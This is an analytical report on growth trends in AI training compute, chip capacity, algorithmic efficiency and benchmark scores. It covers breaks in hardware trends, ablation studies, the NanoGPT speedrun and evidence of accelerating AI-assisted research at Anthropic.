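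OpenAI's chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, had only about 15 data points and included well-known results that "used a lot of compute for their time", such as AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. AlphaGo Zero was on a different scale from most other research. Sevilla and colleagues explain the discrepancy by saying that OpenAI fitted one trend where there were two. On their figures, training compute for ordinary milestone models grew about 1,500-fold in five years. The other factor of 200 in OpenAI's total is the gap between those models and the giant ones that companies had started to build. A line from the lower group to the upper group is steeper than the trend within either.

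A later analysis made the opposite mistake. In 2021, as Sevilla and colleagues recount, Alex Lyzhov added newer models to OpenAI's data and argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 in 2020 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, while OpenAI's trend would have predicted about 550 times as much. Ending OpenAI's series with AlphaGo Zero had made growth look too fast, and starting Lyzhov's comparison with it made growth look too slow.

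### The disputed large-scale era

Sevilla and colleagues proposed that a separate trend of large-scale models began in late 2015 with AlphaGo. Large companies trained these models, and the compute used to train them doubled about every ten months. Compute for other milestone models kept doubling every five to six months, as before. The paper's abstract says the large models used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the others, but its conclusion says two to three orders of magnitude (100 to 1,000 times).

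The evidence for this era is thin. The large-scale group has 16 models in one table and 19 in another. The researchers first picked its members by intuition, then found a statistical threshold that justified the choice. Other thresholds gave similar results, but the researchers say they are not confident in the distinction between large-scale models and the rest. Among models that set a new compute record, compute grew equally fast before and after September 2015.

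The two trends also could not have continued together for long. Training compute was growing 0.2 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year faster for ordinary models than for large ones, which would have closed a hundredfold gap in seven to ten years. Epoch AI's 2024 study no longer split the models into two groups and found the slowdown around 2018 instead. Both results may reflect the same event, in which companies rapidly increased the compute for their largest runs and then had to increase it more slowly from that higher level.

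### How fast the world adds AI chips

The newest series measures the computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this total had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch attributes the 2023 surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which increased demand for computing power, and to Nvidia's new H100 chip, which supplied much of that power.

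Nine months earlier, Epoch AI had described growth with a single rate. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises that estimate as 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. The figures are compatible, because one year at 6x followed by two at 2.5x averages about 3.3x a year. But if they continue for five years, 3.3x a year leads to four times as much growth as 2.5x.

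A slowdown also takes longer to show up in total capacity than in new sales. Suppose sales growth drops abruptly from 6x a year to 2.5x. Because each year's sales are large compared with the stock of older chips, total capacity still grows about 3.9x in the first year after the slowdown, 2.9x in the second and 2.6x in the third. The latest data fit that pattern. According to *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's page of recent findings, compute capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6x in the year to November 2026.

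It is too early to say whether the pace really changed in 2024. If sales were also growing about 2.5x a year before 2023, the surge was a one-time jump, after which the old trend resumed. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a pause between chip generations, as Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Quarterly figures are also volatile. For example, the computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

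The largest single sites have grown faster than the industry as a whole. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing power in one data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. It rose from the equivalent of 80,000 H100 chips, at a Google site, to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026. In January 2028, the largest planned site would have the equivalent of 3.7 million, compared with about 5.2 million if the trend continued. The plans are therefore three or four months behind the trend, though companies could still announce larger sites or miss their schedules.

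There may have been an earlier acceleration here, but the data are too limited to confirm it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a doubling time of nine months for leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025. It tracked individual clusters rather than whole sites, and its data covered only 10 to 20% of global capacity.

### Counting the breaks

The table lists every candidate break, and the loose count includes every row. The strict count includes a break only if the growth rate on a log scale changed by at least half and the new pace lasted ten years. The break must also either still be clear after allowing for the many dates searched or have a well-understood physical cause. The strict count includes each event only once.

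| Series | Years observed | Break | Yearly growth | Likely cause | Contested? | Strict count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar, all computers | 1850–2006 | About 1944 | 1.01x to 1.57x | Electronics | Only the exact year | Yes |
| Same | Same | About 1975 | 1.44x to 1.24x | Unknown | Yes, the evidence is weak | No |
| Same | Same | About 1985 | 1.24x to 2.10x | Unknown | Partly, the mix of machines changed | Yes |
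| Clock speed | 1938–2022 | About 2005 | 1.3x to almost flat | End of Dennard scaling | No | Yes |
| Computation per dollar, ordinary processors | 2000–2022 | 2005 | 1.57x to 1.23x | End of Dennard scaling | Only the exact date | No, same event |
| Same | Same | 2015 | 1.23x to 1.03x | Slower chip progress, perhaps AI demand | Yes, depends on the mix of chips | No |
| Computation per dollar, graphics processors | 2006–2022 | 2015 | 1.39x to 1.21x | Unknown | Yes, the date was an assumption | No |
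| Training compute, milestone models | 1952–2022 | About 2010 | 1.5x to 4.4x | Spending, helped by graphics processors | No | Yes |
| Training compute, large-scale models | 2015–2022 | Late 2015 | Jump, then 2.3x | Corporate budgets | Yes | No |
| Training compute, top 10 | 2010–2024 | About 2018 | Slowed to 4.2x | Perhaps the need for dedicated clusters | Yes | No |
| AI computing power sold per quarter | 2023–2026 | About 2024 | 6x to 2.5x | End of a surge in demand | Yes, the record is short | No |

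The strict count is four breaks and the loose count is 11. The strict count would be three without the 1985 break, which is the least certain of the four. The loose count overstates the number of separate events. It includes the end of Dennard scaling twice, the two breaks in 2015 share a date that Coyle and Hampton imposed on both series, and the breaks in late 2015 and 2018 may be one event.

Three of the four strict breaks were accelerations. Among the seven breaks that appear only in the loose count, all but the jump in late 2015 were slowdowns. This is partly because five of the seven come from the last 12 years, which is too recent to meet the ten-year rule with the data available.

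### Physics and spending

Physics ended Dennard scaling and made the acceleration of the 1940s possible, although the US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Spending explains most of the 2010 break and probably the disputed one in late 2015. It also drove the 2023 surge, though the H100 contributed. The cause of the 1985 break is unclear.

Breaks in hardware trends have affected training compute less than one might expect. About five years after clock speeds stalled, training compute began to grow nearly four times as fast on a log scale, because developers bought more chips and used types that could do many calculations at once. Price-performance now accounts for about a quarter of the growth in frontier training compute on a log scale. If it stopped improving but the other drivers of the current 5x yearly growth continued, training compute would still grow about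 3.4x a year. With a slowdown in price-performance as severe as the one after 2005, training compute would grow about 3.9x a year.

Spending has grown much faster than hardware has improved. According to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, the most expensive cluster in June 2022 cost $200 million, and three years later xAI's Colossus had over $7 billion of hardware. Spending thus rose 35-fold, while price-performance at 1.49x a year would have improved only 3.3-fold. The comparison is somewhat favorable to AI because the 2022 machine, Frontier, belonged to a government laboratory. Power use has also grown faster than energy efficiency. The power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every 13 months while their performance doubled every nine, so on a log scale about 70% of the performance growth came from using more power and only 30% from better performance per watt.

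Breaks caused by spending can happen within a year and can reverse. The surge in chip sales lasted about one year, whereas the limit on voltage has held for two decades. Money can also run short. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, and that they would then have to rely more on savings or borrowing.

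So far, the leading developers have outgrown the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, and each dollar buys more computing power every year. In 2025, those two companies and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute. Starting from 25%, their share could double only twice before reaching 100%.

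## Does algorithmic progress come steadily or in jumps?

An average efficiency gain of 2.8x a year could come from dozens of small improvements every year or from a few enormous ones each decade. Progress is harder to forecast in the second case because the next breakthrough may be many years away, whereas with many small improvements, good and bad luck largely even out.

### Rare, large steps outside AI

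The widest survey covers ordinary computer algorithms, for tasks such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the algorithms that solve the same problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if the number of steps it needs in the worst case grows more slowly with the size of the input. By that test, the average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

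The speedup from such an algorithmic improvement grows with the size of the problem. A simple way to sort n items takes about n² steps, and a better one takes about n log₂ n. For 1,000 items, the better method takes about 10,000 steps instead of 1 million, a 100-fold speedup. For a million items, it takes about 20 million steps instead of a trillion, a 50,000-fold speedup.

Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, even for large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because a method whose number of steps grew exponentially with problem size was replaced by one whose steps grew far more slowly. The median family improved 6% a year for inputs of a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. The share of families that improved faster than computer processors was 18%, 30% and 43% at those three sizes.

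Sherry and Thompson describe algorithmic improvements as "large, but infrequent", in contrast to the smooth progress of hardware. One example is the problem of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The first algorithm, in 1977, took n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years, researchers had cut this to n² and then n log n, and in 1982 they reached n. For a list of a million numbers, the three improvements cut the number of steps by factors of a million, 50,000 and 20. There has been no further progress by this measure, because any algorithm has to read all n numbers. Efficiency grew by an average of 1.9x a year from 1977 to 2020, but all of that growth came by 1982.

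These results don't transfer directly to AI. The survey includes only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, and training a neural network doesn't. The survey also ignores gains from doing more work in parallel, which have been very important in AI.

### Taking a transformer apart

An MIT group that includes Thompson looked for similar steps in language models. The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the group's paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tries to identify the inventions responsible. The group began with ablation experiments, in which researchers undo one design choice in a working model and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same loss. They used a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters.

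| Design choice | Older version | Newer version | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model rescales its internal signals | After each block | Before each block | 1.87x |
| Rule for updating the parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67x |
| How the model marks the position of each token | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44x |
| Function applied inside the network | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17x |
| How the size of the updates changes during training | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05x |

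These gains don't simply multiply. Multiplying the gains from the separate experiments, excluding the update rule, gives 3.55x, but reversing the other four choices together lost only a factor of 1.33. The paper suggests that the parts of a design work best with one another, so one old part among new ones does more damage than a consistently old design.

The researchers also compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that process text one token at a time. At this small scale, the switch to transformers and all the later changes brought a combined gain of 7.9x. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, raises the total to about 76x. That leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

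Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger training runs. The group trained LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and fitted the same formula to each type:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model could remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Ten times more compute therefore divides a transformer's removable loss by 10^0.093, or 1.24. An LSTM needs about 24 times more compute for the same reduction, because 10^(0.093/0.067) is about 24. So each time a transformer's compute rises tenfold, the ratio of the compute an LSTM needs to match it to the transformer's own compute more than doubles. A transformer with the older design choices had an exponent of 0.089, close to 0.093, so those choices matter about equally at every scale.

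The second change that depends on scale is in how developers divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan scaling, a recipe from 2020, put most extra compute into larger models. With ten times as much compute, a developer would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2 each. The paper's formula puts the gain from rebalancing at 1.2x for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and about 18x for one of 10²⁴, if developers really had been following the old recipe.

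At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for a notable model in 2023, the total gain since LSTMs is 3,360x.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352x | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6x | 12% |

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from algorithmic progress may be only about 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would bring in ten years. So a small laboratory and a large one could see very different rates of algorithmic progress over the same decade, even if they used the same inventions.

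The 3,360x estimate depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest experiments used roughly 100,000 times less compute than the 2023 models. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would range from 485x to 35,860x. Few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow their gap with transformers. The finding that two changes account for most of the gain is more reliable than the total, since it held in all of these tests.

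The 3,360x total is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000x. Better data could explain much of that gap. The MIT group ran no experiments on data and left data improvements out of its total, though one study it cites reported a tenfold gain from a newly filtered dataset. Developers can filter data a little better every year, so this part of the progress may have been gradual.

### How a few inventions can look like a steady rate

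If these results are right, a smooth yearly rate may be an average over a few large changes, amplified by rising compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives an example in which developers keep using the same mixture-of-experts transformer and invent nothing more, while compute grows 4.1x a year. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM still grows by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale, while their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at 2x.

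The apparent progress in this example would slow as soon as compute growth did. If compute grew only 1.5x a year, the 63% would fall to about 15%, even with no change in the research. An analyst looking only at the efficiency series might conclude that researchers had run out of ideas.

Forecasters also risk double counting. A forecast based on a transformer scaling law already includes the benefit of training transformers at larger scale, so adding an efficiency rate measured against LSTMs would include part of that benefit again.

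### The case for many small gains

Many small improvements can add up to fast and fairly steady progress. Fifty 2% gains in a year compound to a 2.7x increase in efficiency. With 40 gains, efficiency still grows 2.2x, and with 60 it grows 3.3x. One tenfold invention every ten years averages 1.26x a year, and all of that growth comes at once.

Evidence on the size of successive improvements comes partly from speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied 1,731 world records in 25 categories. They found that improvements shrink along a power law:

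typical size of the nth improvement = size of the first × n^β

For video games, β averaged −0.93, so the tenth improvement is typically about a ninth as large as the first. The same kind of model worked for AI benchmarks, based on 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. There β was about −0.57, so the tenth improvement is still about a quarter as large as the first. (For benchmarks, size means the change in the log-odds of an error, which allows for the limits at zero and 100%.)

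Individual improvements vary widely around this curve. About 2% of the model's predictions were off by more than a factor of seven, and Erdil and Sevilla conclude that at most about one in 50 improvements should be ten times larger than recent ones. Only a few of the 25 speedrunning series had a lasting change of pace, and none clearly had two. But a developer can break a benchmark record by using more compute, so the AI results describe progress in general, not only algorithmic progress.

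A contest with fixed hardware removes most of that problem. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) documents the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 fastest on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The first entry took 45 minutes. By March 2026, according to METR (2026), 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

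| Period | Improvements | Training time (minutes) | Total speedup | Average speedup per improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 20 | 45 to 2.93 | 15x | 15% |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | 56 | 3.00 to 1.43 | 2.1x | 1.3% |

In the first period, the largest single speedup was 1.47x and the median was about 1.09x. The five largest together gave 5x, or 59% of the period's progress on a log scale, so the gains were far from equal even in this period. The second period starts slightly higher because the organizers changed the timing rules. Its average improvement was about a tenth as large as the first period's, while Erdil and Sevilla's average curve for video games would have predicted about a seventh.

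The records came at uneven intervals. Nobody set one between early June and early October 2024, and then 19 followed in less than four months. The record time stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recounts. Progress could look stalled or very fast depending on which quarter was measured.

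The newest improvements are small and take a lot of work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...* reports a later count of 82 improvements and a 33-fold speedup. METR estimated that each further 1% takes about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that fail. At that rate, doubling the speed again would take about 1,100 hours, and probably more if returns keep diminishing. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that in June 2026 an automated system from the company Recursive cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, a gain of just under 3%.

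A METR researcher used an AI coding assistant to sort the records by how original their ideas were. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as changing a setting or adopting a new software library, produced about 21x of the 31x improvement. On a log scale, that is 89% of the progress, almost the same share that two large changes account for in the MIT paper.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. The speedrun began with a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs had already happened. Its model has only 124 million parameters, too few to reveal gains that need large runs, and the contest has lasted about two years. Some shallow records also relied on other people's deep ideas. For example, one contributor gained about 43% in speed by adopting FlexAttention, a sophisticated library someone else had written.

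Still, the speedrun suggests that the MIT ablations miss many useful small changes. Part of the 31x came from software that ran the same calculations faster, which wouldn't count as a saving in FLOP. But the training data needed also fell, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion by early 2025. The starting point was far from the best available method, which helps explain the large saving. METR cites two separate analyses that estimate FLOP efficiency has grown only 1.6x to 1.7x a year since the original GPT-2 of 2019. That is well below Ho and colleagues' 2.8x, as one would expect if algorithms help less at small scale.

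Some speedrun gains may shrink in larger models. Jordan reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the October 2024 method matched the performance of GPT-2 at that size for $233, compared with $576 for a standard training run, a gain of 2.5x. For the small model, the October method was 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than the first entry. The two comparisons use different tests of performance, so they only weakly suggest that the gain fell with scale.

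### Sudden discoveries, gradual adoption

A sudden discovery can produce a gradual trend in trained models if developers adopt it slowly. Suppose an invention makes training ten times more efficient, and the share of developers using it grows over five years: 10% after one year, 30% after two, 60% after three, 90% after four and 100% after five. Average efficiency (the geometric mean) then rises to 1.3x, 2x, 4x, 7.9x and 10x its original level. A line fitted to these values shows growth of about 1.7x a year, although there was only one discovery.

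Algorithmic improvements can take months to reach large models. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun introduced the Muon optimizer there in October 2024, and it immediately made training 1.26 times faster. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models that used Muon, came out nine months later, in July 2025. Developers need time to learn whether a method works at scale, and they rarely change a large training run once it has started. Many of the speedrun improvements from the second half of 2025 had not yet appeared in any publication outside the project when *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* came out.

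Some algorithmic discoveries are never used in practice. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm, published in 1990, multiplies very large matrices in fewer steps than earlier methods. Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation, because its fixed overhead outweighs the savings for any matrix of realistic size. A history of publications would therefore show a jump in 1990 that did not occur in computing performance.

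Gradual progress can also show up as a burst when people adopt several years of it quickly. During the speedrun's first eight months, contributors mostly imported or adapted methods that other researchers had developed over several years. By METR's count, imported ideas account for 6.7x of the total speedup, adapted ones for 3.0x and those invented in the contest for 1.6x. A forecaster who extrapolated from the early pace would have mistaken a one-time catch-up for the normal rate of invention.

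A post that Willison (2026) quotes estimates that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5x a year, with many of the latest gains coming from the speedrun. This figure averages over seven years and many sources of savings, including cheaper and faster hardware, so it also can't show when individual ideas appeared.

### How many large innovations in a decade?

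Each source implies a different rate, partly because each counts something different as a large innovation.

| Source | What counts | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Sherry and Thompson | Any reduction in the growth of steps with input size | About 0.3 per problem per decade |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | A change whose benefit grows with compute | Two between 2012 and 2023, one of them worth more than tenfold |
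| Erdil and Sevilla | A benchmark gain about ten times larger than recent ones | At most 0.2 per benchmark per decade |
| NanoGPT speedrun | A single speedup of at least 1.5x | None among the first 20 improvements |

The first rate is based on the assumption that researchers have had 50 years, on average, to improve each family. They improved 34% of the known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. By then, some algorithms had become impossible to improve, and others may have become harder to improve. The third rate is based on the assumption that a benchmark has ten record improvements in a decade, but the average benchmark in the dataset had fewer than four in total.

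Rates for a single problem or benchmark are too low for AI training as a whole, because training combines many algorithms, any of which could have a breakthrough. The MIT figure of about two per decade is the closest to what a forecaster needs, but it depends on only two events, which researchers identified with hindsight, and it stops in 2023, before reasoning models. The speedrun is too short to give a rate per decade, but it shows that many contributors can work for almost two years without finding an improvement as important as the transformer.

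The count of recent innovations may also be too low. In the MIT experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9x to 29x within the small range of runs tested, and the group extrapolated it to about 77x at 2017 compute levels. A researcher who compared the two designs only in the smallest runs would have missed most of the difference. An equally important invention from the past two years could look like a small gain until someone tries it in a much larger run.

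## Has AI progress changed pace since 2024?

Most of the evidence on individual algorithms ends in 2023 or comes from small models, so it can't show whether progress has sped up since. Capability scores can show a recent change in pace because testers score every important model soon after its release. If scores start to rise faster while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the extra gain must come from better algorithms and training methods, or from something else not counted in training compute.

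Suppose a tenfold increase in training compute adds seven points on the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. With compute growing 5x a year, larger training runs then add about five points a year. If frontier progress speeds up from eight points a year to 15, the part that doesn't come from larger training runs more than triples, from three points a year to ten, although the total less than doubles.

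Part of that remainder may come from computation done when people use a model, which doesn't count as training compute. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so each use takes more computation.

### The bend in 2024

Using scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had been rising 90% faster since April 2024, at about 15 points a year, up from eight. It found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

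The earlier ECI rate depends on very few models. On Epoch's scores, the frontier rose 7.9 points a year from Google's GLaM in December 2021 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. If the period starts instead with GPT-3.5, only three months after GLaM, the rate is 4.2 points a year. Progress accelerated with either starting point, but how much is uncertain.

The April date is also odd because the first reasoning models came out five months later. A later analysis by Epoch AI suggests an explanation for the early date. It fits one line to the record-setting reasoning models, which gained 14 points a year, and another to the record-setting non-reasoning models, which gained six. In September 2024, the reasoning line starts almost five points above the other, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. If extended backwards, the lines cross in early 2024. An analyst who lets the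 trend bend but not jump will therefore tend to date the bend several months too early.

METR's estimates of the doubling time have changed too. It originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3x a year. After METR released a new version of the test in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, put current growth at about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024. That March, METR corrected a mistake in its fit, which lowered its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the corrected doubling time for the period after 2023 is about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. This is equivalent to growth of about 7x a year, with a range of 5x to 11x.

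METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from seven months to about four partly because METR added longer tasks to its test and removed flawed ones. The 40% acceleration Epoch reported would have shortened a seven-month doubling time only to five months.

### Eight curves and four metrics

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for an acceleration more thoroughly. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a math index it built from several tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no external tools. Epoch fitted eight curves to each metric's scores over time.

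| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models may start at a different level and improve at a different pace |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that join | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Pace rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Pace rises steadily |
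| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Pace itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch compared the curves using expanding-window validation. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released by June 2024 and measured the curve's prediction errors over the following months. It then added the next model to the fit and repeated the process. This tests how well each curve predicts later models, which cross-validation with random groups does not. Epoch had chosen beforehand to focus on forecasts six months ahead.

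It also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions held in all of them. One version interpolates between record-setting models day by day, so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress.

The reasoning split performed best across the ECI, the time horizon and the math index, but several of the accelerating curves did about as well on individual metrics. In the split, reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The test gives good evidence of an acceleration but can't distinguish a single change of pace from a pace that keeps rising, which would lead to very different forecasts for 2030. Epoch also tested this split after reasoning models had already succeeded, which gave it an advantage that validation on past data can't fully remove.

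A straight line fitted the WeirdML data best, showing no acceleration. Developers have not focused on training models to work with so few attempts and no tools, which may explain the difference. But the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test could easily have missed a break.

"Reasoning model" is also a loose label for several changes made within a few months of one another. Developers used more compute to produce each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by reward), and had models write out intermediate steps. The split shows when the pace changed but not how much each of these contributed.

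### Anthropic since October 2025

A second acceleration may have begun in late 2025. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after an 11-week investigation. METR staff saw Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and staffing. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

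Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9x as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on the company's in-house version of the ECI (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x). METR's summary, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, is that the company appears to have made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two.

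The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other developers' models. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised it. That comparison period begins at about the time of the 2024 break that Epoch found, when the pace nearly doubled. If METR is right, the pace has since about doubled again.

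METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% refers to the extra 0.9 in the 1.9x estimate, AI assistance accounts for about 0.7 of it and other factors for about 0.2.

That attribution is less certain than the acceleration. Part of the evidence comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, in which employees using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with the Claude Mythos 5 model. These answers don't measure the pace of model improvement, which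 rose only about twofold. People may do many more small tasks without speeding up the most important ones, and a faster programmer still has to wait for experiments to finish.

Code output raises the same problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output. But he assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

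METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He also promised that Anthropic would share its own analysis of its pace within weeks.

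Anthropic's earlier statements give some support to METR's estimate. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two, described it as more likely too high than too low, and still called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed its early warning threshold.

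### Why the public frontier still looks straight

The best public models show no such doubling. Using scores available on 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier had risen in a straight line since September 2024. None of the 13 record-setting reasoning models is much more than two points from that line. The latest, Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, scored 162.5, and the line gives 162.0 for its release date.

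Progress may still have accelerated modestly without showing clearly in the public data. Separate lines fitted to Epoch's scores rise about 13 points a year up to October 2025 and about 17 afterwards, a ratio of nearly 1.4. This is weak evidence, because the difference is only about two standard errors and the second line is fitted to just six models. The ratio is, however, close to the 1.4x that METR obtained when it included other developers.

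Unreleased models can explain some of the gap between the two series. Suppose a developer's internal models improve by 27 points a year, but the delay before release grows from two months to eight over that year. The public then sees only six months of internal progress, or about 13.5 points, and the public trend looks unchanged. METR's data included three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026, after the last model on Epoch's line. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

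But he also reports that adding the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration only to about 1.9x, from about 1.7x in one of Anthropic's own model reports. Most of the difference from Epoch's series must therefore have another cause, and a likely one is Anthropic's changing position relative to its rivals. On Epoch's scale, the company had the best public model in February 2024, was three points behind in September 2025, and led again in June 2026. Its best public models gained about 13 points a year between the first two dates and 22 between the last two, an acceleration of 1.7x. Part of that acceleration came from Anthropic falling behind and then catching up, which does not speed up the frontier as a whole.

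New public releases will help settle the question. Epoch's trend line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, and the 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model is 166 to 176. If the public frontier had improved at 1.9x its old pace since June 2026, it would be at about 177 on that date, just outside the interval. At 1.4x, it would be at about 173, which would still be consistent with the old trend.

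### A faster rise in research skill

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of research skill, shows another possible break in December 2025. It measures how well a model designs experiments and learns from their results. The model describes each experiment in words, and a second model, the same for every participant, writes the code and runs it on a single H100 chip. The eight tasks cover problems such as choosing training data and fine-tuning a model. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time.

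The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and took the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. Their main measure is

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed for a given score ÷ compute the model needed for the same score

If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2x. The model's choice of experiments then has the same value as running the expert's experiments on a chip twice as fast.

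The researchers tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six attempts per task. GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03, o1 had 0.07 and Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, had 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier doubled every 14 months (interval 6.6 to 54) until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0) afterwards. The test for a break allowed for an unknown date, and a break this strong came up by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 simulated samples.

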